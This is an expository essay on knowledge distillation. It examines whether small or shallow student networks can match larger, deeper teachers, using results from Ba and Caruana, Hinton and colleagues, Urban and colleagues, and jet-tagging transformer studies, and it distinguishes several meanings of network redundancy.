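# Why small neural networks can imitate larger and deeper ones, and where the imitation fails

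## Teachers, students and what redundancy could mean

Knowledge distillation trains one neural network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The student usually has fewer weights or layers than the teacher, so it needs less storage and computation. Most engineers who use distillation do so for this reason.

Distillation also bears on the more theoretical question of whether large trained networks are redundant, i.e. whether they have more weights or layers than the task requires. A student often ends up more accurate than an identical network trained directly on the original data. Ba and Caruana reported in 2013 that shallow networks could match deep ones by copying them, and many readers took this to mean that large trained networks are redundant. Papamakarios (2015), in *Distilling Model Knowledge*, asked whether the extra size is necessary or whether a smaller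 model could represent the same function. But "redundant" can mean several things, and an experiment that supports one meaning may have no bearing on another.

### Layers, weights and hard labels

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values. Its basic part, the unit or neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds the results and a constant called a bias, and passes the sum through a simple curve called the activation function. One common curve leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs, so a computer has to work through the layers in order. Depth is the number of layers, and width is the number of units in a layer. The activation function is essential because two layers without it can be replaced by one, as Hanada (2026) shows in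 *Deep Learning for Physicists*.

Hanada builds a deliberately tiny network for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. It has 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a 28 × 28 image, two hidden layers (the layers between input and output) of four units each, and ten outputs, one per digit. That makes 784 × 4 + 4 × 4 + 4 × 10 = 3,192 weights, plus 18 biases. Nearly all the weights connect the pixels to the first hidden layer, and a third hidden layer of four units would add only 16 more weights. The network classifies over 80% of the digits correctly, compared with about 95–98% for networks with a few hundred hidden units.

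In a set of labelled training examples, the label for an image of a 7 is a hard label, a list of ten numbers with a 1 in the position for 7 and 0 everywhere else. The network outputs ten probabilities, one for each digit. The cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct digit, which is about 0.1 if that probability was 0.9 and 2.3 if it was 0.1. Each training step computes how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves all the weights a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss. Training repeats this step over many examples. Researchers measure accuracy on separate test images because a network can fit its training examples and still do badly on new ones.

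### Soft targets and temperature

Before it outputs probabilities, the network computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. A formula called softmax turns the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, which ordinary use sets to 1. Suppose that a network gives three classes the logits 10, 20 and 30.

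| Logit | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.000000002 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0.000045 | 0.24 |
| 30 | 0.99995 | 0.67 |

If a teacher's logits for three classes are 10, 20 and 30, its output at temperature 1 is almost the same as a hard label. The second class is about 22,000 times as probable as the first, but both probabilities are so small that they hardly affect the student's loss. At temperature 10, the logits become 1, 2 and 3. The order of the classes stays the same, but all three probabilities are now large enough to affect the loss.

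The teacher's full set of probabilities (or logits) is a soft target. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher that assigns a cat photograph probabilities of 0.72 for cat, 0.20 for fox, 0.06 for dog and 0.02 for rabbit. The hard label is just "cat", so it omits the information in the soft target that this particular cat looks rather like a fox.

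To compare a student's probabilities $q$ with the teacher's probabilities $p$, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities match exactly and positive otherwise. For example, a teacher and two students might all give 0.72 to cat, with the first student matching the teacher on every other class and the second swapping the probabilities of fox and rabbit. Both students have a loss of about 0.33 on the hard label, but their divergence from the teacher is 0 for the first and about 0.41 for the second. Some papers instead write the loss as a cross-entropy with the soft targets. This differs from the divergence only by a quantity that depends on the teacher alone, so both losses push the student's weights in the same direction.

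### The procedure

Distillation in its basic form has three steps.

1. Train the teacher on labelled data, by whatever means give the best result. The teacher may be one large network or an ensemble, which is a group of models whose outputs are averaged.
2. Run the teacher on a transfer set of inputs and record its outputs. The inputs can be the original training examples or new ones, and they need no labels.
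3. Train the student on the same inputs, with the recorded outputs as its targets.

If step 2 used a raised temperature, the student trains at that temperature too and goes back to 1 afterwards.

The method works the same way in a language model, where the classes are the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) and every position in a text has its own soft target. Storing the full list of probabilities for every position takes a lot of space. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026) runs a teacher with 32 billion weights over the text once and stores only its 100 highest logits per position. The student then trains on these logits together with the hard labels. *Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs* (2026) also describes the alternative, which keeps both networks in memory and computes the teacher's whole distribution at each step. This gives the student more information but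 takes more memory and computation.

The choice of transfer set matters a good deal. A student usually cannot match its teacher on every possible input, but it only needs to match it on the kind of input it will be used for, and images of digits are a minuscule fraction of all possible greyscale images. Papamakarios tested the effect of the transfer set by distilling an ensemble with 98.67% accuracy on MNIST into one small network. With the MNIST training images as the transfer set, the student reached 97.46%. With random noise it reached 91.98%, which is surprisingly good for a network trained without any images of digits. The same small network trained directly on the labels got 97.14%, so with plenty of data the advantage of copying was within the margin of error. The advantage was clear when Papamakarios kept only a tenth of the training data and used a generative model, fitted to that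 tenth, to produce new inputs for the teacher. The student then scored 96.64%, against 94.43% for direct training.

### From model compression to distillation

The procedure goes back to 2006, when Cristian Bucilă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil called it model compression. Their teachers were large ensembles of many different kinds of model, which were accurate but far too big for most uses. They had the ensemble label a large set of unlabelled data, then trained a single small neural network on those labelled examples. The small networks often matched the ensembles with about a thousandth as many parameters. Much of the work went into building the set of examples, called the transfer set. When real data was scarce, they used an algorithm named MUNGE to make synthetic examples by combining and perturbing existing ones.

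The name "distillation" and the usual form of the loss come from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They argued that people tend to identify a network's knowledge with its particular weights, and that it makes more sense to identify it with the mapping from inputs to outputs, which a different network could also carry. Their loss has two terms:

$$L = (1-w)\,T^2\,H\big(p^{(T)}, q^{(T)}\big) + w\,H\big(y, q^{(1)}\big)$$

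Here $H$ is cross-entropy, $p^{(T)}$ and $q^{(T)}$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities at temperature $T$, and $y$ is the hard label. The first term trains the student to match the teacher, and the second trains it to predict the correct answer. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with a considerably lower weight $w$ on the hard labels. They kept the second term because a small student cannot match the soft targets exactly, and it helps if its errors are in the direction of the correct answer.

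The factor $T^2$ needs some explanation. The pull of the soft term on the student's logit $z_i$ is $(q_i - p_i)/T$. At a high temperature the probabilities also draw closer together. With $N$ classes, and logits that average zero for each example, $q_i$ is roughly $(1 + z_i/T)/N$. If the teacher's logit is $v_i$, the pull becomes

$$\frac{q_i - p_i}{T} \approx \frac{z_i - v_i}{N T^2}$$

so doubling the temperature cuts it to about a quarter, and multiplying by $T^2$ restores the balance between the two terms. The expression also shows that distillation at a very high temperature amounts to minimising the squared difference between the two networks' logits, a technique that Caruana and his collaborators had already used. Lower temperatures pay less attention to the very negative logits, which the teacher's own training barely constrained. For students with only 30 units per layer, temperatures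 between 2.5 and 4 worked best. With 300 or more units, anything above 8 gave similar results.

The first test in "Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" used MNIST. The teacher had two hidden layers of 1,200 units, about 2.4 million weights in total, and made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network with two hidden layers of 800 units, about 1.3 million weights, made 146 errors when trained on hard labels alone and 74 when also trained to match the teacher's soft targets at temperature 20.

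### Three claims about redundancy

Hinton and colleagues' speech-recognition experiment is more useful for thinking about redundancy. They trained ten networks of about 85 million weights each, identical except for their random starting values. On average, a single network classified 58.9% of short slices of audio correctly, and averaging the ten networks' predictions raised this to 61.1%. They then distilled the ensemble into one network the size of a single member, which scored 60.8%. In *Dark knowledge*, a set of slides on this work, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean call a big ensemble "highly redundant".

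The ensemble is redundant in the sense that one network can do nearly as well as all ten. As far as these numbers go, it is not redundant in the sense that nine of the networks could be deleted without much loss, because the remaining network would be at 58.9%. Nor could it be replaced by training one network of that size on the labels with the same recipe, which also gives 58.9%. The same three senses of redundancy apply to a single large network.

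**A smaller network with nearly the same function exists.** Distillation tests this directly, since a student that closely matches its teacher is an example of such a network. A student that doesn't match is much weaker evidence, because training may have missed weights that would have worked. Showing that no network of a given size can match the teacher requires a mathematical proof. The claim has to specify a size because a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if it is wide enough, though the width required can be enormous. Accuracy alone is a weak check that two functions are nearly the same, since two networks that are each right on 90% of inputs can give different answers on up to 20% of them. A proper test measures fidelity, which is how closely the student's outputs match the teacher's, on a specified set of inputs.

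**Parts of this trained network can be removed.** Researchers test this by pruning, which means deleting weights, units or layers and seeing what happens. In optimal brain damage, an early version from 1990, Le Cun and colleagues estimated how much setting each weight to zero would raise the loss, deleted the weights that mattered least, retrained the rest and repeated. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018) reports that later methods can remove over 90% of the weights without harming accuracy. A pruned network that still behaves like the original is also an example of the smaller network in the first claim. But a student's success doesn't show which of the teacher's weights, if any, are idle, because the student learns its own weights. Even successful pruning doesn't show that the deleted weights were idle if the network was retrained, because the remaining weights may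 have taken over their work.

**The smaller network could have been trained without the large one.** This can be tested by training the small network on the original data and comparing it with the same network trained on the teacher's outputs, but it is easy to make the comparison unfair. In the MNIST experiment above, the teacher was trained with shifted copies of the images and with dropout, which switches off random units during training to prevent overfitting. The small network that made 146 errors had neither. The experiment therefore measures how much soft targets add to plain training, but not how well the small network would have done on labels with shifted images and dropout.

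Pruning research shows how much the last two claims can differ. Frankle and Carbin note that pruned networks work but reach lower accuracy when trained from scratch. They found an exception when the surviving weights are reset to the exact values they had before training. Subnetworks with 10–20% of the original weights or fewer can then match the full network's accuracy on small image tasks. With new random starting values, the same subnetworks did far worse. So some small networks train well on their own, but the procedure for finding them begins by training the large one. That matters a great deal to someone hoping to save on training, though hardly at all to someone who only wants a model that takes less compute to run.

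### Fewer weights or fewer layers

"Smaller" is also ambiguous, because it can mean fewer weights or fewer layers. Removing weights saves memory and arithmetic, while removing layers reduces the number of steps that a computer must carry out in order. A network can lose layers and still gain weights if the remaining layers become wide enough.

In *FitNets* (2014), Romero, Ballas and colleagues made the student deeper than its teacher, the opposite of what Ba and Caruana had done. Their student had 19 layers and about 2.5 million weights, while the teacher had fewer layers but about 9 million weights. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the student scored 91.61% and the teacher 90.18%. Ba and Caruana's best shallow student, which had a different teacher, needed about 70 million weights to reach 85.8%. Romero and colleagues also trained the deep student's middle layer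 to predict the output of one of the teacher's hidden layers, which helped because very deep students were hard to train with soft targets alone. Their teacher therefore had more weights than the task required, but the result gives no reason to think that it had too many layers.

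## The 2013 experiments: shallow networks trained to copy deep ones

In *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (2013), Ba and Caruana ask why deep networks are more accurate than shallow ones. They imagine a network with one hidden layer that learns from a million labelled examples and gets 86% of test examples right, and a deeper network that learns from the same examples and gets 91% right. The deeper network might do better because it has more weights, or because depth lets the same number of weights express more complicated functions. Depth might also steer training towards useful functions, or the usual training methods might work better on deep networks.

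A shallow network that does badly when trained on labels may be unable to represent an accurate function, or training may have failed to find one that it could represent. Training a deep network on the same labels and comparing the results can't show which explanation is right. So Ba and Caruana trained a deep network first, then trained a shallow one to copy its outputs. If the copy is accurate, the shallow network can represent an accurate function, even if it did badly when trained on labels.

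The first version, from December 2013, covered only speech recognition. Ba and Caruana added an image task for the version published in 2014 at NIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

### Copying logits through a bottleneck

The students learned from the teacher's logits alone, with no hard labels and no temperature. For $n$ training examples, the loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \lVert g(x_t) - z_t \rVert^2$$

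where $z_t$ is the teacher's list of logits for example $x_t$ and $g(x_t)$ is the student's. Squared error on logits counts a mismatch on an unlikely class as heavily as the same mismatch on the likeliest one.

Matching logits also preserves information that probabilities leave out. The logits 10, 20 and 30 give exactly the same probabilities as −10, 0 and 10, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Ba and Caruana thought that the teacher was treating inputs with these two sets of logits very differently, and that the student should learn to do so as well. This is debatable, since adding a constant to every logit never changes the teacher's answer, and a student could match all the probabilities and still have a large loss. In practice, squared error on logits worked better than the two alternatives they tried, Kullback–Leibler divergence and squared error on probabilities.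 Kim, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Mean Squared Error Loss in Knowledge Distillation*, likewise got better students from squared error on logits than from the divergence.

The students' size was a more practical problem. A network with one hidden layer needs a very wide layer to have as many weights as a deep network. Each input in the speech task is a list of 1,845 numbers, so just connecting it to a hidden layer of 400,000 units would take 1,845 × 400,000 = 738 million weights. Ba and Caruana found that large shallow networks took several weeks to train, even on a graphics processor.

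They solved this with a linear bottleneck, a narrow layer without an activation function, placed between the input and the hidden layer. If the input has $D$ numbers, the hidden layer has $H$ units and the bottleneck has $k$ units, the weight matrix $W$ becomes a product of two much smaller matrices:

$$W = UV, \qquad U \in \mathbb{R}^{H \times k}, \quad V \in \mathbb{R}^{k \times D}$$

The number of weights falls from $HD$ to $k(H + D)$. With $k$ = 250, the 738 million weights become about 100 million. Students then trained in one or two hours, not counting the time to train the teacher, compared with 8–12 hours for the deep networks.

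After training, one can multiply $U$ and $V$ together and get an ordinary network with one hidden layer, so the bottleneck doesn't make the network deeper in any important sense. The bottleneck does restrict what the network can represent, because all 400,000 hidden units receive the input through the same 250 weighted sums. The submitted draft of *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* was wrong about this. In the reviews that NIPS published with the paper, one reviewer pointed out that a bottleneck can only reduce a network's representational power, and Ba and Caruana corrected the final version.

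The bottleneck also makes the number of weights depend on whether its two matrices are kept separate or multiplied together. Ba and Caruana report about 180 million weights for their largest speech student, which is roughly right if the matrices are separate. Multiplying them together would produce a network with over 800 million.

### Speech recognition on TIMIT

TIMIT is a set of recordings of American English speakers reading sentences. Ba and Caruana cut the recordings into overlapping 25-millisecond slices, called frames, and gave the network each frame together with the seven frames on either side. The network had to identify which of 61 speech sounds, or phones, the frame belonged to and which of three stages of the sound it was, so it had 183 outputs. A separate program converted these frame-by-frame outputs into a sequence of phones, and the phone error rate measures the mistakes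 in that sequence.

The training set had 1.1 million frames. The teacher was an ensemble of nine convolutional networks, which reuse the same small groups of weights at many positions in the input. The networks had different designs and somewhat different training data, and Ba and Caruana averaged their logits to get the student's targets. They had no extra unlabelled speech for the transfer set, so they reused the training frames without the labels. This is not ideal, because a teacher may have overfitted the examples it trained on. They chose an ensemble partly to compensate, since a student with a more accurate teacher can lose some accuracy in copying and still perform well.

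| Network | Trained on | Weights, as reported | Phone error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, 8,000 units | Labels | 12 million | 23.1% |
| One hidden layer, 50,000 units | Labels | 100 million | 23.0% |
| One hidden layer, 400,000 units | Labels | 180 million | 23.6% |
| Three hidden layers of 2,000 units | Labels | 12 million | 21.9% |
| Single convolutional network | Labels | 13 million | 19.5% |
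| Ensemble of nine convolutional networks | Labels | 125 million | 18.5% |
| One hidden layer, 8,000 units | Ensemble's logits | 12 million | 21.6% |
| One hidden layer, 400,000 units | Ensemble's logits | 180 million | 20.0% |

Going from 8,000 to 400,000 hidden units slightly increased the error of networks trained on labels, but it cut the error by 1.6 percentage points for students, which were trained on the teacher's outputs.

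The small network started 4.6 points behind its teacher, the ensemble (23.1 − 18.5), and copying improved it by 1.5 points, closing about a third of the gap. The large network started 5.1 points behind and improved by 3.6, closing about 70% of the gap.

Some of the small network's 1.5-point improvement could come from a change in its design. It had dropout but no bottleneck when it learned from labels, and a bottleneck but no dropout when it learned from the ensemble. The two 400,000-unit networks both had the bottleneck, so the comparison between them, which showed the larger improvement, is better controlled.

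The small student is the most relevant test of the claim that a shallow network can equal a deep one with the same number of weights. Its error was 21.6%, against 21.9% for the network with three hidden layers. The 0.3-point difference is small for a test set of 24 speakers, but the claim only requires the student to match the deep network. Ba and Caruana report about 12 million weights for each network. That is correct for the three-layer network, but the student's layer sizes imply about 4 million weights with the bottleneck in place and 16 million with the two matrices multiplied together. Neither figure weakens the claim much.

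The large student came within half a point of the single convolutional network, using about 14 times as many weights. This result shows that one very wide layer can come close to a carefully designed deep network on this task, but it doesn't support the idea that the deep network was bigger than it had to be.

### Images, and a mistaken count of weights

The second task was to classify the CIFAR-10 photographs. Ba and Caruana found that networks without convolution did badly on it at any depth. One with two ordinary hidden layers of 2,000 units got 57.8% of the test images wrong. They therefore gave the student one convolutional layer, followed by pooling (which keeps the largest value in each small neighbourhood of the image), a bottleneck of 1,200 linear units and a hidden layer of 30,000 units. The student now had more than a single hidden layer, but it was still much shallower than the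 teachers, which had three convolutional layers and a further hidden layer.

A network of the student's design had an error of 21.8% when trained on labels. The student's error was 15.1% when it copied a single teacher with 12.0% error, and 14.2% when it copied an ensemble of four convolutional networks. The ensemble's error was 11.0%, so the student that copied it again closed about 70% of the gap between the label-trained network and its teacher.

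This time the student also learned from a million unlabelled images, which Ba and Caruana added to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images from the larger collection that CIFAR-10 came from. The network trained on labels couldn't use the added images. The improvement from 21.8% to 14.2% therefore reflects both better targets and 21 times as many images, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The speech experiment is stronger evidence for the effect of better targets because every network in it learned from the same frames.

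The draft and the published paper both misreport the sizes of the CIFAR-10 teachers, giving about 35,000 weights for a single teacher and 140,000 for the ensemble. *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?* (Urban, Geras and colleagues, 2016), a follow-up that Caruana co-wrote, lists the same networks at 2.1 million and 8.6 million weights.

The teacher's design shows that the later count is right. Its last convolutional layer produces 128 feature maps, which are grids of numbers showing where in the image each filter responded. A hidden layer of 1,000 units takes all of these grids as input. Even if each grid had shrunk to a single number, this layer would need 128 × 1,000 = 128,000 weights, more than three times the reported total of 35,000. If each of the three pooling steps halves the width and height of the image, the 32 × 32 input shrinks to 4 × 4, and the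 layer needs 4 × 4 × 128 × 1,000 weights, or about 2 million, which agrees well with the later figure. Ba and Caruana don't explain how they arrived at 35,000.

With the wrong count in the published table, the 70-million-weight student appears to be 2,000 times as large as a single teacher. The correct ratio is about 33, or about 8 compared with the whole ensemble. The student was still much larger than the networks it copied, and it was less accurate.

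### Training methods or capacity

Ba and Caruana infer from these results that the main obstacle for shallow networks is how they are trained, and that there is little sign of a limit on what they can represent. They think deep networks may succeed partly because they suit current training methods, and that better methods might produce equally accurate shallow networks.

Part of this inference is very well supported. The 400,000-unit network had an error of 23.6% after learning from labels and 20.0% after copying, so a lack of capacity can't explain the higher error.

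Ba and Caruana also varied the size of the networks. With about 1 million weights, shallow and deep networks trained on labels and shallow students were all about equally accurate on TIMIT. At larger sizes, the shallow networks trained on labels were less accurate than the other two. The students matched the deep networks up to about 4 million weights and were more accurate beyond that. The deep networks stopped improving at around 10 million weights, while the students improved until around 100 million.

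Ba and Caruana also trained students with 8,000 and 160,000 hidden units on a series of increasingly accurate teachers. Students of both sizes improved as the teachers did, which Ba and Caruana take as a sign that the students had not yet run out of capacity. That seems fair for the teachers they tried, but it doesn't show that a student could match its teacher. The smaller student was worse than the larger one with every teacher, so size mattered, whether because of capacity or because wide networks are easier to train.

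Ba and Caruana attribute the weaker results of shallow networks trained on labels to overfitting rather than a lack of capacity. On TIMIT, the 8,000-unit network trained on labels reached its best accuracy early and then got worse, even with dropout, while the student showed little tendency to do this. They conclude that copying acts as regularization, the general name for anything that discourages overfitting. A NIPS reviewer asked whether blurring the labels would work as well, for instance by giving the correct class 0.95 and dividing the remaining 0.05 equally among the other 182. Ba and Caruana replied that they had tried such targets and the results were much worse than with the teacher's outputs. They gave no numbers, but if this is right, the benefit depends on how the teacher spreads its probability over the wrong classes. *A Theoretical Analysis of Soft-Label vs Hard-Label Training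 in Neural Networks* (2024) also fits their view, since it offers an explanation for why two-layer networks can succeed with far fewer units on soft labels than on hard ones.

The more ambitious part of Ba and Caruana's inference is that a better method could train an equally good shallow network directly from the labels. On TIMIT, their procedure used only the original labelled speech and produced an accurate shallow network. They argue that the data must therefore contain enough information to train one, and that a better algorithm could perhaps skip the intermediate step of training a deep teacher.

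It may be possible to train a shallow network to the same accuracy without a deep teacher, but the experiment doesn't show this. The harshest of the five NIPS reviewers argued that depth helps a network use limited data more efficiently, and that this explained the results at least as well. On that view, the hard part is finding a function that holds up on new speech, which the teacher has already done, and it is much easier to train the student to copy that function. Ba and Caruana's evidence of overfitting fits this account, because a network that overfits can fit its training data but generalises poorly, and generalising is where depth should help, on the reviewer's account. The reviewer also objected that mathematicians had long known that one sufficiently wide hidden layer can approximate any decision boundary. This objection is weaker, because the theorem doesn't specify the width needed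 for speech, and Ba and Caruana found that 8,000 units were enough to equal a particular three-layer network.

Better evidence for direct training came a few years later. May, Bagheri Garakani and colleagues (2017), in *Kernel Approximation Methods for Speech Recognition*, trained shallow models on labels with no teacher at all. Each model amounts to a network with one hidden layer, whose first set of weights is random and never changes. The activation function is a cosine, and training adjusts only the weights that lead to the output. May and colleagues improved these models in three ways:

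- They drew random hidden units in several rounds, each time keeping those with the largest output weights.
- They put a linear bottleneck between the hidden layer and the output.
- They decided when to stop training with a measure that tracks recognition errors more closely than cross-entropy does.

The resulting models were generally competitive with deep networks on four speech datasets, including TIMIT, and about 25,000 hidden units were often enough. This makes Ba and Caruana's conjecture much more plausible for speech, where a shallow network can apparently do well without a deep one to copy. The result isn't direct evidence about images, where Ba and Caruana needed convolution to get good results.

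### Weak points in the comparison with deep networks

Ba and Caruana compared the small student, which copied an ensemble, with a three-layer network trained on labels. They didn't report results for a three-layer network that copied the same ensemble. Such a network would probably do better than one trained on labels, because copying an ensemble improved a deep network in Hinton and colleagues' speech experiment. The deep networks on TIMIT also stopped improving at about 10 million weights, possibly because of the labels rather than the networks' design. The result therefore shows that a shallow network trained to copy a teacher can match a deep network trained on labels. Measuring what depth itself contributes requires giving both networks the same teacher, as Urban and colleagues later did with students of different depths.

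No student in the published paper matched its teacher. The best speech student was 1.5 points behind the ensemble, and the best image student was 3.2 points behind. Ba and Caruana attribute the speech gap to the shortage of unlabelled data. They may be right, but the image student had a million extra images and was still further behind.

The student and teacher could have the same error rate and still compute substantially different functions. Ba and Caruana's argument is about a shallow network that mimics a deep one with high fidelity, but their tables report accuracy, not how often the two networks agree. Phone error is an especially indirect measure of agreement because it also depends on the program that turns frame-by-frame outputs into a sequence of phones. Among the models that May and colleagues trained on TIMIT, the correlation between cross-entropy on held-out frames and phone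 error was −0.21, so models with lower cross-entropy did not generally make fewer phone errors.

The experiments also don't show whether the teachers contained idle weights or layers, since Ba and Caruana removed nothing from them. Their draft said that if a shallow network can mimic a deep one with the same number of weights, then the function learned by "the deep net" does not have to be deep. A NIPS reviewer suggested "that deep net" instead, so that nobody would read the sentence as a claim about deep networks in general, and Ba and Caruana made the change.

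Another reviewer doubted that the results would hold for larger datasets, since deep networks might benefit more from the extra data. Ba and Caruana answered that they weren't sure either. More data might let deep networks learn details that shallow ones struggle to represent, but it might also make the teacher's function smoother and easier to copy, and provide a larger transfer set for training the shallow network.

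## Repeat experiments that vary the student's depth

In 2016, Urban and colleagues, including Caruana, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with a limit on the students' size. Ba and Caruana's best image student had about 33 times as many weights as a single teacher, so it couldn't show whether a shallow network can match a deep one with the same number of weights. Urban and colleagues' students had between 1 million and 31.6 million weights, while the three best individual teachers had between 2.5 and 5.8 million. In their abstract, they conclude that deep convolutional networks do need to be deep and convolutional.

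### Image students with the same teacher

Urban and colleagues trained 129 networks, each with eight convolutional layers and two more hidden layers, and averaged the logits of 16 of them to make the teacher. This ensemble got 93.8% of the test images right, compared with 92.78% for the best single network and 89.0% for the ensemble that Ba and Caruana used.

The transfer set consisted of flipped, cropped and recoloured copies of the training photographs. Urban and colleagues recorded the ensemble's logits for these copies in advance, so every student learned from the same images in the same order. Unlike in 2013, the shallow and deeper networks all copied the same teacher, which makes the effect of depth easier to see.

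Some students had one to four convolutional layers followed by an ordinary hidden layer. Others had no convolutional layers, only one to five fully connected hidden layers, in which every unit receives every output of the previous layer.

| Student | 1 million weights | 3.16 million | 10 million | 31.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No convolution, 1 hidden layer | 65.8% | 68.2% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
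| No convolution, 2 hidden layers | 66.2% | 70.9% | 73.4% | 74.3% |
| No convolution, 5 hidden layers | 66.4% | 70.0% | 71.4% | 71.5% |
| 1 convolutional layer | 84.5% | 86.3% | 87.3% | 87.7% |
| 2 convolutional layers | 87.9% | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.3% |
| 3 convolutional layers | 90.7% | 91.6% | 91.9% | 92.3% |
| 4 convolutional layers | 91.3% | 91.8% | 92.6% | 92.6% |

Widening a student with one convolutional layer was a very poor substitute for adding a second. The smallest two-layer student was slightly more accurate than the largest one-layer student, even though the latter had over 30 times as many weights.

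But each extra layer helped less than the one before. In students with 31.6 million weights, the second convolutional layer added 2.6 points, the third 2.0 and the fourth 0.3. The four-layer student came within 0.2 points of the best single teacher, which had eight convolutional layers and had learned from labels. So the teachers were deeper than their accuracy required, at least if the student can have more weights. No student had eight convolutional layers, so the experiment doesn't show whether one that deep would have got closer to the ensemble's 93.8%.

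Some of the improvement may come from pooling. Up to three layers, each added convolutional layer came with another pooling step, which lets later units respond to a larger region of the image. The three-layer and four-layer students both had three pooling steps, and the fourth layer added only 0.2 to 0.7 points, depending on the student's size.

Convolution made the biggest difference. The largest student with one hidden layer and no convolution scored 70.2%, and adding fully connected layers never raised the score above 74.3%. A fully connected layer has to learn what a wheel looks like separately for each position, but a convolutional layer avoids this by reusing its weights across positions.

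Urban and colleagues also trained networks of the four convolutional designs, each with 10 million weights, on labels. Copying the teacher instead raised accuracy from 84.6% to 87.3% with one convolutional layer and from 91.75% to 92.6% with four, so it helped shallow networks more. This comparison is fairer than the one in 2013, when the student had a million extra images. Here, the networks trained on labels had similarly altered images, a search for good settings, and dropout, which harmed the students. But the one-layer student was still less accurate than the two-layer network trained on labels, which reached 88.9%, so adding a second convolutional layer improved accuracy more than copying an excellent teacher did.

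### How much a failed student proves

A failed student is weaker evidence about capacity than a successful student, because the failed one might have done better with a different learning rate or different starting weights. Urban and colleagues expected to report failures, so they worked hard to make the students as good as possible.

They used Bayesian optimisation to choose the learning rate, the scale of the starting weights, the width of each layer and other settings. This method fits a statistical model to the results of the training runs so far, predicts which untried settings are likely to do well, tries them and updates the model. With less careful tuning, a low score could be mistaken for the limit of a shallow network. Their student with one convolutional layer and 3.16 million weights scored 86.3%, while Ba and Caruana's 70-million-weight student, also with one convolutional layer,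 had scored 85.8%. The better teacher and more varied images must have helped too, but 85.8% was clearly not the limit for a network of that kind.

Even a careful search can miss good weights. With 31.6 million weights, fully connected students with five hidden layers did worse than those with two. In preliminary runs with 100 million weights, students with four or five hidden layers did not benefit from the extra size. A wider network can represent anything a narrower one can, because the surplus weights can be zero, so the obstacle was probably training or overfitting, not capacity.

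The evidence about convolutional depth is stronger because deeper students did better at all four sizes. At the largest size, the four-layer student was 4.9 points ahead of the one-layer student, whereas making the one-layer student over 30 times larger had gained only 3.2 points. This is good evidence about what ordinary training can achieve with a given number of weights, but it doesn't prove that the shallower networks lack the capacity to do as well.

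### Particle jets and very small transformers

Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026), in *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, varied the depth of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer is made of blocks, each with an attention step that updates each input item using information from the others, followed by a small network that processes each item separately.

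Here the items are particles. A jet is a narrow spray of particles from a collision, and the network classifies each jet as coming from a top quark or as background, meaning that it came from a lighter quark or a gluon. The main score, background rejection, is measured at the threshold where the network accepts half of the top-quark jets. A score of 500 means that the network also accepts one background jet in 500.

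Agarwal and colleagues trained students of one fixed width with different numbers of blocks, with and without the best teacher, a transformer with 2.1 million weights and a score of 644. The teacher had been pretrained on 100 million simulated jets and then trained on this task.

| Blocks | Weights | Score, labels only | Score, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 433 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 19,000 | 222 | 257 |
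| 2 | 38,000 | 300 | 435 |
| 3 | 57,000 | 346 | 492 |
| 4 | 76,000 | 373 | 563 |
| 6 | 113,000 | 371 | 584 |
| 10 | 188,000 | 394 | 588 |

The distilled two-block student scored 435, compared with 394 for the ten-block network trained on labels. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences in the table mean little. Two-block students of two other teachers scored 408 and 425, and the 408 could be higher than 394 by luck. The AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random top-quark jet above a random background jet, is more convincing. It was between 0.9855 and 0.9858 for the three two-block students and 0.9851 for the ten-block network, whose repeat runs typically differed by only about 0.0001.

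The ten-block student still did better than the two-block student when both copied the same teacher, scoring 588 against 435. It also had five times as many weights, but Agarwal and colleagues trained narrower ten-block students too, which allows a rough comparison at equal size. A distilled ten-block student with 16,000 weights scored 488, while the one-block student with 19,000 scored 257. At around 80,000 weights, four blocks and ten blocks did about equally well (563 and 557). On this task, depth seems to matter a great deal up to three or four blocks and very little after that.

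Two of the students gained nothing from any teacher. The student with no blocks averages its particles before it can compare them, so it cannot use most of what the teacher has learned. The other had ten blocks but was too narrow, with only 1,200 weights and four numbers to describe each particle. It scored 115 when trained on labels and 112 after distillation. A student of a different design, with the symmetries of special relativity built in, improved from 358 to 416 with only 1,800 weights.

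Copying therefore seems to help most when the student is strong enough to follow the teacher but not already as good. *Enhancing deep learning models for time series classification via knowledge distillation* (2026) reports a similar pattern across 112 datasets, for students that varied in width and in the number of attention heads (parallel attention steps within a block). The mid-sized students improved most. The smallest did worse than its teacher on 105 datasets, and the largest was about as good as the teacher but hardly benefited from copying.

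### Which mistakes the jet students copied

Agarwal and colleagues also measured fidelity, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's and student's probabilities, averaged over the test jets. They paired six teachers with five student designs of about 200,000 weights each. Distillation reduced the divergence in all 30 pairs, by more than half on average. After distillation, the 1,200-weight transformer was no closer to its teacher than the same network trained on labels. In the depth experiment, distillation reduced the divergence least for the shallowest students.

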